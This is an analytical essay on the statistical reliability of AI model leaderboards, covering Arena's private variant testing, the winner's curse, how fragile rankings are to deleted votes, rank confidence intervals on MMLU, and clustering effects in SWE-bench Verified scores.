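The gap between the two Mavericks came mainly from tuning. The experimental version's score of 1,417 may have been a good estimate of how often Arena's voters would choose its answers, and more votes would only have narrowed the interval around it. But the score belonged to a different model from the one Meta released. When The Decoder's reporter switched on style control, Arena's correction for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. That is still far above 32nd, so length and formatting probably explain only part of its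 advantage. The correction cannot remove the effects of features it does not measure, such as a friendly tone.

### How many versions companies tested

The largest study of private testing is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which combined records of about 2 million Arena battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Because Arena's published data omit private tests, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed ten private versions to Google and 27 to Meta, which tested them in the weeks before the Llama 4 launch. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43. Reka, a small startup, had one, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

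These counts are estimates, because models sometimes give the wrong answer when asked who made them. The period also happened to include Meta's launch, and other companies may have tested just as many versions before their own launches. The researchers disclose that many of them work for Cohere, which competes with these companies on Arena, and that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing in few battles.

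In its reply, Arena did not dispute the count of 27. It said that any developer could test as many versions as its system had room for, that large laboratories submitted more because they built more, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also rejected the charge of an "unstated policy", because it had published its rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024. Yet Arena promised that a future version of those rules would explicitly state that developers may test several variants. Cohere's complaint that smaller developers did not know about this option is therefore believable, even if Arena never meant to exclude them.

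### How much private testing raised scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* contains a simulation and a small experiment on the live site. The simulation's reported results are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. By the arithmetic above, the variants' measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second.

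Arena objected to this dependence. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, it argued that the simulation behind the original figure only drew numbers from a normal curve and that the gain came entirely from the spread the researchers had chosen. In Arena's own simulation of identical submissions, 50 variants with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points. The simple formula gives about 14 points for that case, or a little under 12 if a third of the votes are ties, since ties make a score less noisy. Arena's figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the effect of chance alone, but it leaves out real differences between versions, which were the main source of the larger gains in the Cohere team's simulation.

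In the live experiment, the Cohere team submitted two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model in March 2025 without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference was noise because the confidence intervals overlapped. This is correct, since the gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But noise is enough to cause the winner's curse, because a company that could withdraw the lower score would have gained four places without changing the model. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097 with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real. Two pairs of models are too few to estimate the typical gain.

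Arena's other argument was that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If a model wins selection after n votes with a bias of b points, and Arena then adds m new votes to the old ones, the remaining bias is roughly

b × n / (n + m)

An 11-point bias after 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 more and to about 1 point after 27,000 more. The bias is therefore largest at launch, when companies announce their scores and journalists report them. New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from tuning a model to voters' taste.

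Arena considers it legitimate for companies to use private testing to find their best version, since a good benchmark should help developers choose. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed with Arena's first response, which stressed that Arena publishes a score only for the model a company releases. That rule is meant to stop a company from attaching one version's score to another, though it failed with Llama 4. A company can still test 27 versions privately and release the one that scored best, and readers who see its score do not know about the other 26.

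### Access to Arena's data

Private testing also gives a company the questions that Arena's users ask, and often their votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2 percent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 percent. Arena mainly disputed the share for open models, which the study put at 8.8 percent and Arena at 40.9 percent. The two defined "open" differently. The study's current version gives 8.9 percent for fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for open-weight ones, which together come close to Arena's figure.

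To test the value of Arena data, the Cohere team trained three copies of a small model that differed only in whether Arena data made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples. It then compared their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the comparisons, and the rise from 23.5 to 49.9 is the headline gain of 112 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the same copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the extra Arena data did not improve the model's academic knowledge.

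Arena replied that a fixed test with an AI judge is not Arena, and the 112 percent figure is indeed a poor guide to how many points a frontier model would gain there. The experiment is still good evidence that training on Arena data can improve answers to Arena-like prompts without improving other abilities, especially as ArenaHard rankings correlate at 98.6 percent with Arena's own. Such training is more useful because prompts repeat. About 7 percent of prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. The study does not establish whether Google, OpenAI or Meta trained on their share of the data, but it infers from the stakes involved that they probably did.

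### How few votes decide first place

Selecting the best of several scores helps a model's rank most when models are close together, because a small error can then change the order. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (ICLR 2026), Huang, Shen and colleagues measured how close the top places are by asking how few votes someone would have to delete to change the leader.

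Trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so their method uses a shortcut:

1. It fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and finds a pair of models with close scores.
2. For each vote, it estimates how much the gap between the two models would change if that vote counted slightly less. Surprising results, such as a top model's loss to a weak one, have the most influence.
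3. It deletes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a set limit.
4. It fits the Bradley-Terry model again without those votes and checks whether the order has changed.

Because of the last step, every reported change of leader is real. The shortcut can miss some smaller sets, so the true minimum may be lower than reported.

The table gives results for platforms with human voters. The last column uses a more cautious ranking, in which a model shares first place unless another model's confidence interval lies entirely above its own. A change in that column means that a model joins or leaves the first-place group.

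| Platform | Votes | Deletions that change the leader | Deletions that change the interval-based first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Vision Arena (images) | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.4%) |
| Webdev Arena (web pages) | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.1%) |
| MT-bench (80 set questions) | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

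The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both preview versions of GPT-4. Removing just two votes, the runner-up's losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th, moved it into first place. The MT-bench ranking was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully designed questions may be the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and with so few the gaps between them may have been wider.

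These percentages don't measure ordinary sampling error. Suppose model A beats model B in 50,500 of 100,000 votes. The standard error of A's share is 0.16 percentage points, so the share is more than three standard errors above an even split, which is strong evidence that voters prefer A. Yet deleting 1,001 of A's wins, about 1 percent of the votes, puts B ahead. With a million votes and the same split, the evidence for A would be much stronger, but deleting about 1 percent would still reverse the order. The percentage that must be deleted depends mainly on the size of the lead. Even professional basketball looks fragile on this test, because deleting 17 of 109,892 games changes the top team.

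Random deletions, which are closer to sampling error, had much less effect. When the researchers deleted a random 1 percent of votes in each of 100 trials, the leader on Chatbot Arena stayed first in 77, and the leader on every other platform stayed first in all 100. Someone who deleted only the votes that hurt a favoured model would also be selecting results, much as a company does when it withdraws its low scores.

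The method is still useful for finding leads that rest on a few unusual votes. It also does not assume that votes are independent, as ordinary confidence intervals do. That matters because one Arena user may cast many votes. If two votes can reverse the order of two models, the models should not count as first and second, though this does not prove they are equal. A 39-point lead, like the American one in the previous section, is much less fragile. If one model had that lead over another after 1,000 matchups, producing a tie would require deleting 112 of its wins.

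### Remedies

The most direct remedy for hidden selection is to publish the score of every version tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena ban the withdrawal of scores and limit how many versions a company may test at once, perhaps to three. Willison suggested adding a footnote to each leading score, listing the number of versions tested and their scores. Arena has not adopted these proposals. Its 2026 rules still let companies test several private versions, and it shares the results only with the company.

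Scoring the released model on fresh votes removes the winner's curse even if the number of attempts is unknown, because chance errors in the old votes cannot affect the new ones. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Under the 2026 rules, Arena labels the score of any model that a company tested anonymously before release "preliminary" until there are "enough" fresh votes. A score from 2,000 fresh votes alone would have an interval of about ±15 points, so it would be fair but imprecise. Another reason to wait is that Bradley-Terry scores can make a newer model look stronger than it is when models have very different numbers of comparisons, according to a study of four ranking methods described in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by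 following these tips*.

An analyst who knows the number of attempts can also adjust for it. For one score with a standard error of 8 points, the 95 percent interval is ±16 points. To keep the same overall risk of error across ten versions, each score needs a 99.5 percent interval, which is ±22 points. With 27 versions, the interval widens to about ±25. This correction is somewhat too strict when the versions differ in quality, because part of the winner's advantage is then real. It also depends on the first remedy, because outsiders cannot correct for attempts they do not know about.

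None of these measures would lower the score of a released model that its maker had tuned to please Arena's voters, because the votes for it would be real. Detecting that kind of gain requires a second test that does not depend on voters' taste, such as MMLU, which served this purpose for Cohere's three small models.

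## Fifteen models ranked on MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an academic test covering 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to virology. Extra Arena data gave Cohere's small models no gain on it. Voters' taste can't affect MMLU rankings, but chance error can. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, worked out how much of a ranking of 15 models remains supported after accounting for that error.

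Neuhof and Benjamini took their data from PromptEval, an earlier project that gave each model MMLU's questions in 100 different wordings. They drew 100 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects, which gave 57 × 100 × 100 = 570,000 right-or-wrong answers per model. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is useful for its method rather than its ranking.

### From paired tests to a range of ranks

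A rank confidence interval is the range of places a model could truly hold, such as third to sixth. Neuhof and Benjamini build it from a simple identity. If there are M models, none of them tied, and rank 1 is the best, then

rank = 1 + (number of better models) = M − (number of worse models)

Nobody knows the true counts, but statistical tests can show that some rivals are better and some are worse. The rivals shown to be better limit how high the model can stand, and those shown to be worse limit how low. Any rival that the tests can't place on either side widens the interval by one rank. For a model called J, the procedure is:

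1. Compare J with every other model on the same material, using a paired t-test in each direction. One test looks for evidence that J is better and the other for evidence that J is worse. Each gives a p-value, the probability of a lead at least that large if the apparent leader were not really better.
2. Take the M − 1 p-values for "the other model is better than J", correct them for the number of tests, and count how many still pass. J's best possible rank is 1 plus that count.
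3. Do the same with the p-values for "J is better than the other model". J's worst possible rank is M minus that count.

The correction matters because 15 models make 105 pairs. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5 percent level would produce about five false differences on average. Neuhof and Benjamini use a procedure that Sture Holm published in 1979. It sorts K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. α is the accepted risk of at least one false claim in the whole set. To give each model a 95 percent interval, they set α at 2.5 percent for each of the two counts.

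Suppose models A, B, C and D average 80, 75, 74 and 69 percent, and the tests give these p-values:

| Claim | p-value |
|---|---|
| A is better than D | 0.00001 |
| A is better than C | 0.0004 |
| A is better than B | 0.004 |
| B is better than D | 0.006 |
| C is better than D | 0.015 |
| B is better than C | 0.21 |

The p-values for the opposite claims are all far above any threshold. Each model has three rivals, so Holm's thresholds are 0.025/3 = 0.0083, then 0.0125, then 0.025. For model C, the p-value for A being better (0.0004) is below its threshold and the p-value for B being better (0.21) is not, so C's best possible rank is 2. The p-value for C being better than D is 0.015. That would be significant in a single test at 0.025, but it is the smallest p-value in its set and is above the 0.0083 threshold that applies to it, so C's worst possible rank is 4.

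For D, the same p-value of 0.015 passes. It is the largest of D's three p-values, and once the two smaller ones have passed, it only has to be below 0.025. This shows that D is worse than all three rivals, so it must be fourth. The p-value is treated differently here because the procedure controls the error rate separately for each model's interval.

Each interval has at least a 95 percent chance of containing its own model's true rank, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Simultaneous coverage is a stronger guarantee, a 95 percent chance that all the intervals are right at once. To get it, Neuhof and Benjamini run Holm's procedure at 5 percent on all M(M − 1) p-values together. With four models there are 12 p-values. The p-values for A's three wins pass, but the next smallest, 0.006, fails because it is slightly above its threshold of 0.05/9 = 0.0056.

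| Model | No correction | Marginal interval | Simultaneous interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–4 |
| C | 2–3 | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2–4 |

A marginal interval suits someone who was interested in one particular model before seeing any scores. Anyone who scans a leaderboard for a surprising newcomer and then reports its rank needs a simultaneous interval, because they have selected a result, much as a company does when it publishes the best of several versions. News stories about a model that has caught up usually start with this kind of search. The main MMLU results use marginal intervals, which make the ranking look more certain than simultaneous intervals would.

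### Where the theory comes from

The counting argument predates its use on AI models. Holm set out the marginal version in a 2013 technical report, and economists developed a more general theory to judge rankings of places. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (2021), Mogstad, Romano and colleagues note that a competitor's rank depends only on the signs of its differences from the others. They therefore build confidence intervals for these differences, wide enough that all of them are likely to contain the true values at once, and count how many lie entirely above or below zero.

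Their example ranks five American commuting zones by how well poor children do as adults. Trenton comes third. Linton is clearly better and Albany is clearly worse, but the data can't distinguish Trenton from Gordon or Jordan, so Trenton's true rank is between 2 and 4.

Jordan's estimate, 0.413, is below Trenton's 0.433, but its standard error is five times as large, and Mogstad and colleagues cannot rule either place out of the top two. Jordan remains a candidate partly because its estimate is imprecise, and a new AI model with few test results could "possibly rank second" for the same reason. Overlapping rank intervals show only that the data have not settled the order, which is weaker evidence of parity than passing an equivalence test.

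Adding competitors also makes ranks harder to estimate precisely. Mogstad and colleagues found fairly narrow intervals for the ranks of the 50 most populous commuting zones, but when they ranked every zone in the country, they often couldn't tell whether a zone ranked high or low.

*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) implements the theory in free software. The software simulates how large the biggest chance error among all the differences is likely to be, instead of using Holm's fixed thresholds. The simulation accounts for the fact that errors tend to be correlated between comparisons that share a competitor, so it usually gives narrower intervals. Neuhof and Benjamini chose Holm's procedure because it is quick and valid however the tests are related. They warn that the software assumes normally distributed estimates and does not suit small samples.

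### What counts as one observation

The t-test needs a unit, the thing that counts as one observation. If d is a model's average lead over a rival, s is the standard deviation of that lead from unit to unit, and n is the number of units, then

t = d / (s / √n)

Neuhof and Benjamini ran the analysis with three different units. The average scores, and so every d, were identical in all three.

| Unit | Number of units | Result | Question |
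|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 570,000 | Every model has a single possible rank | Who leads on this set of answers? |
| One wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | Nearly the same clean order | Would the order survive new wordings of these questions? |
| One subject, averaged over its questions and wordings | 57 | Intervals overlap, and three models could be fourth | Would the order survive new subjects like these? |

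The same lead can be decisive or negligible depending on whether the analysis treats answers or subjects as its units. Suppose one model leads another by half a point, and exactly one of the two is right on 20 percent of answers. With 570,000 answers as units, the standard error of the lead is √(0.2/570,000), or 0.06 points, less than an eighth of the lead. Now suppose the lead varies from subject to subject with a standard deviation of 5 points, because the weaker model is better at law and worse at physics. With 57 subjects as units, the standard error is 5/√57, or 0.66 points, which is larger than the lead.

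The first calculation wrongly treats 100 wordings of one question as 100 separate pieces of evidence. A model that doesn't know a fact will miss most of the wordings, so the 100 answers carry less information than 100 independent ones would. Neuhof and Benjamini say this analysis supports conclusions only about the specific evaluation set. Even there it adds little, since the recorded scores already show which models did better on those answers.

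The subject analysis has wider intervals than the wording analysis because models' relative strengths vary much more between subjects than between wordings. The smaller number of units, 57 subjects against 100 wordings, does not explain the difference. When Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the wording analysis with 57 wordings picked at random, the results stayed consistent.

People can therefore cite the same scores to argue that a model is behind, since every gap is significant in the answer-level test, or that it has caught up, since many gaps are not significant in the subject-level test. The subject-level test is the relevant one for claims that a model matches the frontier in general knowledge, because those claims extend beyond MMLU's own questions. However, it establishes less about whether a model is behind or has caught up. Keller and colleagues draw the same distinction between benchmark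 accuracy and generalized accuracy.

The subject-level intervals have weaknesses too. They treat the 57 subjects as a random sample from a larger population, but MMLU's makers chose the subjects, and several are closely related, such as high-school and college mathematics. The subject-level intervals were the only ones of the three that changed when Neuhof and Benjamini replaced the t-test with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. The finding that intervals overlap is better supported than the exact number of models that could rank fourth.

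### Subjects that separate nobody

Neuhof and Benjamini also ranked the models within single subjects. In clinical knowledge, the rankings separated several groups of models, but in virology nearly all 15 models could have held nearly any rank. By their criterion, 27 of the 57 subjects were "non-informative", meaning that 14 or all 15 models could have been in the top three.

They describe the models as almost equivalent in virology, which goes further than their evidence. Each subject had only 100 questions, so the models could differ by several points without a statistical test detecting it. These virology questions don't separate the models, but a longer set might.

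Neuhof and Benjamini suggest dropping such subjects and ranking the models on the other 30. Choosing subjects after looking at the results introduces a selection effect, so they divide the 5 percent risk of error, allotting 1.5 percent to the choice of subjects and 3.5 percent to the final ranking. This keeps the intervals valid, but the ranking now describes a different test. If a model ties with its rival on 27 subjects and leads by an average of 4 points on the other 30, its lead is 4 points on the shortened test and 2.1 on the whole one. The shortened test helps someone looking for differences between models, but it leaves out the subjects that would support a claim that two models are level.

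### A margin of two points

With 570,000 answers as units, the gaps in the middle of the MMLU ranking are tiny but all statistically significant. To set aside gaps too small to matter, Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the tests with an indifference margin of 2 points, so a lead counted towards the ranks only if there was evidence that it exceeded 2 points. The intervals then overlapped under all three choices of unit, including the one that had given every model its own place.

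This margin works in the opposite direction from the one in an equivalence test. Here the starting assumption is that one model leads another by 2 points or less, and it is rejected only if there is strong enough evidence of a larger lead. A test with few questions will rarely provide that evidence, so it would give wide, overlapping ranks to models that were really 5 points apart. With very large samples, the choice between the two approaches matters less because the measured gap is close to the true one on those questions.

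Neuhof and Benjamini say the margin should either be set in advance from knowledge of the subject or be derived from a separate part of the data. They use two points as an illustration and don't argue that it is the right margin for MMLU.

### Why resampling fails when models tie

A common shortcut for rank intervals is the bootstrap, the resampling method that Arena once used for its score intervals. The analyst reranks the models in each new sample and takes the middle 95 percent of each model's ranks as its interval. The organisers of PISA, the international school tests, used this kind of method to give countries a "range of ranks".

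Bootstrap intervals for ranks are unreliable when models are equally good, which is the situation a parity claim describes. Suppose 30 models are equally good and one of them ranks fifteenth by chance. The bootstrap resamples the same data that put that model in the middle, so its resampled ranks cluster there and rarely reach 1 or 30. The resulting interval might be 8 to 23, which is too narrow, because a model tied with all the others could have ranked first or last.

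In the companion paper *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) tested the bootstrap and the paired tests with Holm's correction on simulated leaderboards whose true order they knew. When some models were tied, the bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 98 percent for the paired tests. At the 95 percent level, the bootstrap's coverage was 71 to 77 percent with ten models and about 57 percent with thirty. This fits with Mogstad and colleagues' proof that, with ties, the bootstrap's coverage falls towards zero as the number of competitors grows.

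Part of the shortfall comes from a strict definition of rank. In the simulations, a tied model's true rank is the whole range of places it shares, and an interval is correct only if it contains all of them. The bootstrap still fails under Mogstad and colleagues' definition, which gives all tied competitors the best shared rank.

When no models were tied, the bootstrap did well and gave much narrower intervals than the paired tests. In one set-up with 30 models and ten observations each, its intervals spanned 15 percent of the possible ranks on average, against 37 percent for the paired tests, and still covered the true ranks 96 percent of the time. The paired tests are more cautious and give wider intervals because their coverage guarantee also holds when models are tied.

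### The rank on a new subject

A model's overall rank says little about where it will come on a particular new task. The companion paper therefore adds a second kind of range, the rank prediction interval, which estimates the places a model is likely to take on a task nobody has tested yet. It works in three steps:

1. Build a rank confidence interval for the model on each of N tasks.
2. Sort the N best possible ranks from low to high, and separately sort the N worst possible ranks.
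3. Choose a risk β and take the entry at position (N + 1) × β/2 in the first list, rounded down, and at position (N + 1) × (1 − β/2) in the second, rounded up. These two ranks are the ends of the prediction interval.

The method assumes only that the new task comes from the same source as the old ones. If it does, its result is equally likely to fall at any position in the sorted lists, so it seldom falls beyond the chosen positions. The total risk of error is at most β plus the risk accepted in the first step.

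For MMLU, Neuhof and Benjamini built prediction intervals from 47 subjects and checked them on the other ten. They set β at 50 percent, so each interval runs from the 12th entry in one list to the 36th in the other. With the 5 percent risk from the first step, the interval is guaranteed to hold at least 45 percent of the time. All 15 models met this low bar on the ten subjects. The strictest useful setting for 47 subjects would raise the guarantee to about 91 percent, but the interval would then stretch to the most extreme result on either side and, for most models, cover much of the table. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the only model whose rank varied little by subject.

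More data will narrow a confidence interval but not necessarily a prediction interval. For example, if a model ranks second in history and eleventh in chemistry, testing it on more questions in both subjects will confirm the difference.

Two models with identical prediction intervals can still differ. The companion paper also analysed TabArena, a benchmark for programs that make predictions from tables of data, and found that two leading programs, RealMLP and CatBoost, had the same interval. RealMLP had narrow rank intervals on some datasets and wide ones on others, while CatBoost had wide intervals on most. A user whose new problem resembles the datasets where RealMLP ranks reliably would have good reason to prefer it.

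### Arena's rank spread

Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's place, a range of ranks calculated from the confidence intervals of the scores. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap.

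Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, call this kind of indirect inference "generally invalid". They argue that a rank depends on differences between models, and that intervals for single scores can give ranges that are too wide in some cases and too narrow in others.

Suppose two independent scores each have a standard error of 3 points. Their 95 percent intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 11.8 points apart, but a direct test of the difference requires only 8.3, so the overlap rule misses some real differences. The rule also doesn't adjust for the number of models. Each of 45 models has 44 rivals, and the more rivals there are, the likelier it is that at least one pair of intervals will separate by chance. The rule is even laxer when a newcomer with few votes is compared with an established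 model with many, because the required gap is then closer to that of a single uncorrected test.

The practical effect was small. The companion paper applied Holm's correction to about 140,000 published Arena votes and compared the results with Arena's spreads for 45 models. The two ranges were identical for 23 models, and the corrected range was wider for 21, usually by one to three places, and narrower for one. The biggest change was for Claude Sonnet 4, whose range went from 27–32 to 25–35.

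The likely reason is that the two methods' thresholds happen to be close. For two scores with equal standard errors, the overlap rule is equivalent to requiring a p-value below about 0.0028. Holm's procedure starts at 0.025/44, or 0.0006, but its threshold loosens with each rival found to be clearly better or worse, reaching 0.0025 when ten are left. Arena's spread is thus a fair approximation for a board of this size, though it may not remain one.

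The two methods agreed completely on the top of that leaderboard. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place. The next seven models, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Meta, had overlapping rank ranges between second and eighth. Meta's entry was the experimental Llama 4 Maverick; the public version had a range of 35–40. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the highest Chinese model, could have ranked anywhere from second to eighth.

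The overlap between the intervals for DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's o3, which was second, does not by itself show that they were level. The difference between their scores is better evidence. o3 led by 6 points, and treating the two estimates as independent gives a 90 percent interval for its lead of about −2 to +14 points. At the upper end, o3 would win 52 percent of votes against DeepSeek's model, so anyone who accepts a margin of 15 points could say that the two were equal on Arena. DeepSeek's model was also 50 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap too large for the intervals to explain.

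### Ranks that depend on the request

A single range of ranks, however carefully built, averages over every kind of request. Avelar Menendez and colleagues let each model's Bradley-Terry strength vary with features of the prompt, such as its topic or length, and then applied the theory of Mogstad and colleagues to the differences in strength between models. On ten models from Arena's published votes, Qwen-Max ranked second on complex programming requests, with an interval of 1–3, and ninth on creative ones, with an interval of 4–10. Grok-4 ranked last on programming and first on creative work, and both intervals contained only one rank.

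In a smaller set of five older models, the order was clear for short prompts, with GPT-4-1106 alone in first place. Beyond 1,127 tokens (the word fragments that models process), any model could have held any of the five places. This uncertainty reflects the data more than the models, because the study assumes that strength changes in a straight line with prompt length and had too few votes to estimate the slope precisely.

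The topic results need some caution because they involve many comparisons, a problem that Holm's procedure was designed to handle. The study reports marginal intervals for ten models in each of ten categories, and as many as five of these hundred intervals could miss the true rank by chance. A reader would pick out the most striking single-category result, Grok-4 alone in first place on prompts that call for specific details, after looking at all hundred. The tables also describe prompts with exactly one category tag, although users' requests often carry several, so some of these rankings are extrapolations from the fitted model.

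## SWE-bench Verified: tasks that pass and fail together

The MMLU ranking was clear when the analysis counted answers but less clear when it counted subjects. Programming tests raise the same issue because their tasks come in groups from the same software projects. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known example, measures whether a model can repair real software.

Each task gives the model a bug report and the project's repository, its full code, as it stood just before the developers fixed the bug. The model edits the code, and hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. The model passes only if every test succeeds. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from the older SWE-bench collection and kept 500 that looked sound. The reviewers expected about 90 percent of the 500 to take an experienced engineer less than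 an hour, according to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI.

CAISI runs 489 of the 500 tasks. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 81.0 ± 1.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 75.3 ± 2.0 percent for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The ± figures are standard errors. The 5.7-point gap amounts to about 28 tasks. How well it supports the claim that the Chinese model is behind, or that it has nearly caught up, depends on how much information the 489 tasks carry.

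### Twelve repositories

All 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The counts below cover the full set and come from *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026).

| Repository | What it is for | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | Building websites | 231 | 46.2% |
| SymPy | Algebra | 75 | 15.0% |
| Sphinx | Writing documentation | 44 | 8.8% |
| Matplotlib | Drawing charts | 34 | 6.8% |
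| scikit-learn | Machine learning | 32 | 6.4% |
| Astropy | Astronomy | 22 | 4.4% |
| xarray | Scientific data tables | 22 | 4.4% |
| pytest | Testing code | 19 | 3.8% |
| Pylint | Checking code style | 10 | 2.0% |
| Requests | Fetching web pages | 8 | 1.6% |
| seaborn | Statistical charts | 2 | 0.4% |
| Flask | Building small websites | 1 | 0.2% |

Nearly half the tasks come from Django, a web framework, and 83 percent come from the five largest repositories, so the overall score depends heavily on Django. A model that led its rival by 10 points on Django tasks and trailed by 4 points in every other repository would lead by about 2.5 points overall. If each repository counted equally, it would trail by about 2.8 points.

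### The design effect

CAISI's published errors match what the usual formula gives for 489 independent pass-or-fail tasks. The standard error of the gap is then 2.7 points, so the gap is about 2.1 standard errors, just enough to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Tasks from one repository are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that knows Django's conventions well has an advantage on many of the 231 Django tasks. Correlated tasks like these provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. In the extreme case, a model would solve either every task in a repository or none of them, and the 489 results would be only as informative as 12 independent results, one per repository.

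Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview twenty people in one village instead of twenty people across the country. The standard correction, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces to the statistician Kish in 1965, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of tasks in each group, or cluster, and r is the correlation between results within a cluster, which equals the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters rather than within them. The formula comes from adding up the variance of the average. Each task contributes its own variance, plus a fraction r of that amount for each of the m − 1 other tasks in its cluster. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of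 the design effect.

Even a small correlation can greatly reduce a test's effective sample size when clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of a safety test with 25 prompts built from each template. An r of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is only about 29 percent of the number of prompts.

If r is also 0.1 on SWE-bench Verified and the 489 tasks are spread evenly over the 12 repositories, about 41 in each, the design effect is 1 + 39.75 × 0.1, or about 5. The 489 tasks then carry as much information as about 98 independent ones. The standard error of the gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 rises from 2.7 to 6.0 points, which makes the gap just under one standard error. Its 95 percent interval runs from about −6 to +17 points, too wide to establish either a lead or parity.

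Assuming equal clusters understates the design effect, because the repositories differ in size. With unequal clusters, m − 1 becomes the number of other tasks in the same repository, averaged over all tasks. That number is 230 for a Django task and zero for the Flask task, and the average over all 500 tasks is 128. With the same r, the design effect is nearly 14, so the 489 tasks give about as much information as 35 independent tasks.

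### How large the correlation is

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Miller measured the effect of clustering in Anthropic models' results on three language tests. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one (implying an r of about 0.5). On MGSM, which contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times the naive one (an r of about 0.3). On RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage, it was 1.1 times the naive one (an r of about 0.1).

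The best evidence for SWE-bench Verified comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which used the task-by-task results of 129 public submissions. It grouped the tasks into three difficulty bands by how many of the other submissions had solved them. Controlling for difficulty in this way reduced the median correlation within a repository to 0.012. Much of the repository effect therefore comes from some projects having harder bugs than others.

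The paired comparison described earlier cancels most of that effect, so pairing lowers the standard error, while clustering raises it. The table shows the 5.7-point gap in standard errors under different assumptions. The paired columns use a guess that 15 percent of the tasks are solved by only one of the two models, and they apply r to the differences between the models.

| Correlation within a repository (r) | Unpaired, equal repositories | Unpaired, actual sizes | Paired, equal repositories | Paired, actual sizes |
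|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.012 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

With a paired comparison, an r of 0.012 and the actual repository sizes, the gap is 2.1 standard errors, the same as in the naive calculation. That agreement is partly luck, since a different rate of disagreement between the models or a slightly higher r would give a different figure. Settling the question requires both models' task-by-task results, which CAISI's assessment does not include.

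Someone who had those results would not need to guess r. Miller's clustered standard error estimates it from the data. Let d be the difference on one task (+1, 0 or −1) and D the average of d over all n tasks. Then

standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ (sum of d − D within one repository)² )

where Σ adds up the repositories. If one model's wins bunch together in a few repositories, the sums inside the brackets are large and so is the error. If wins and losses are mixed within each repository, they cancel.

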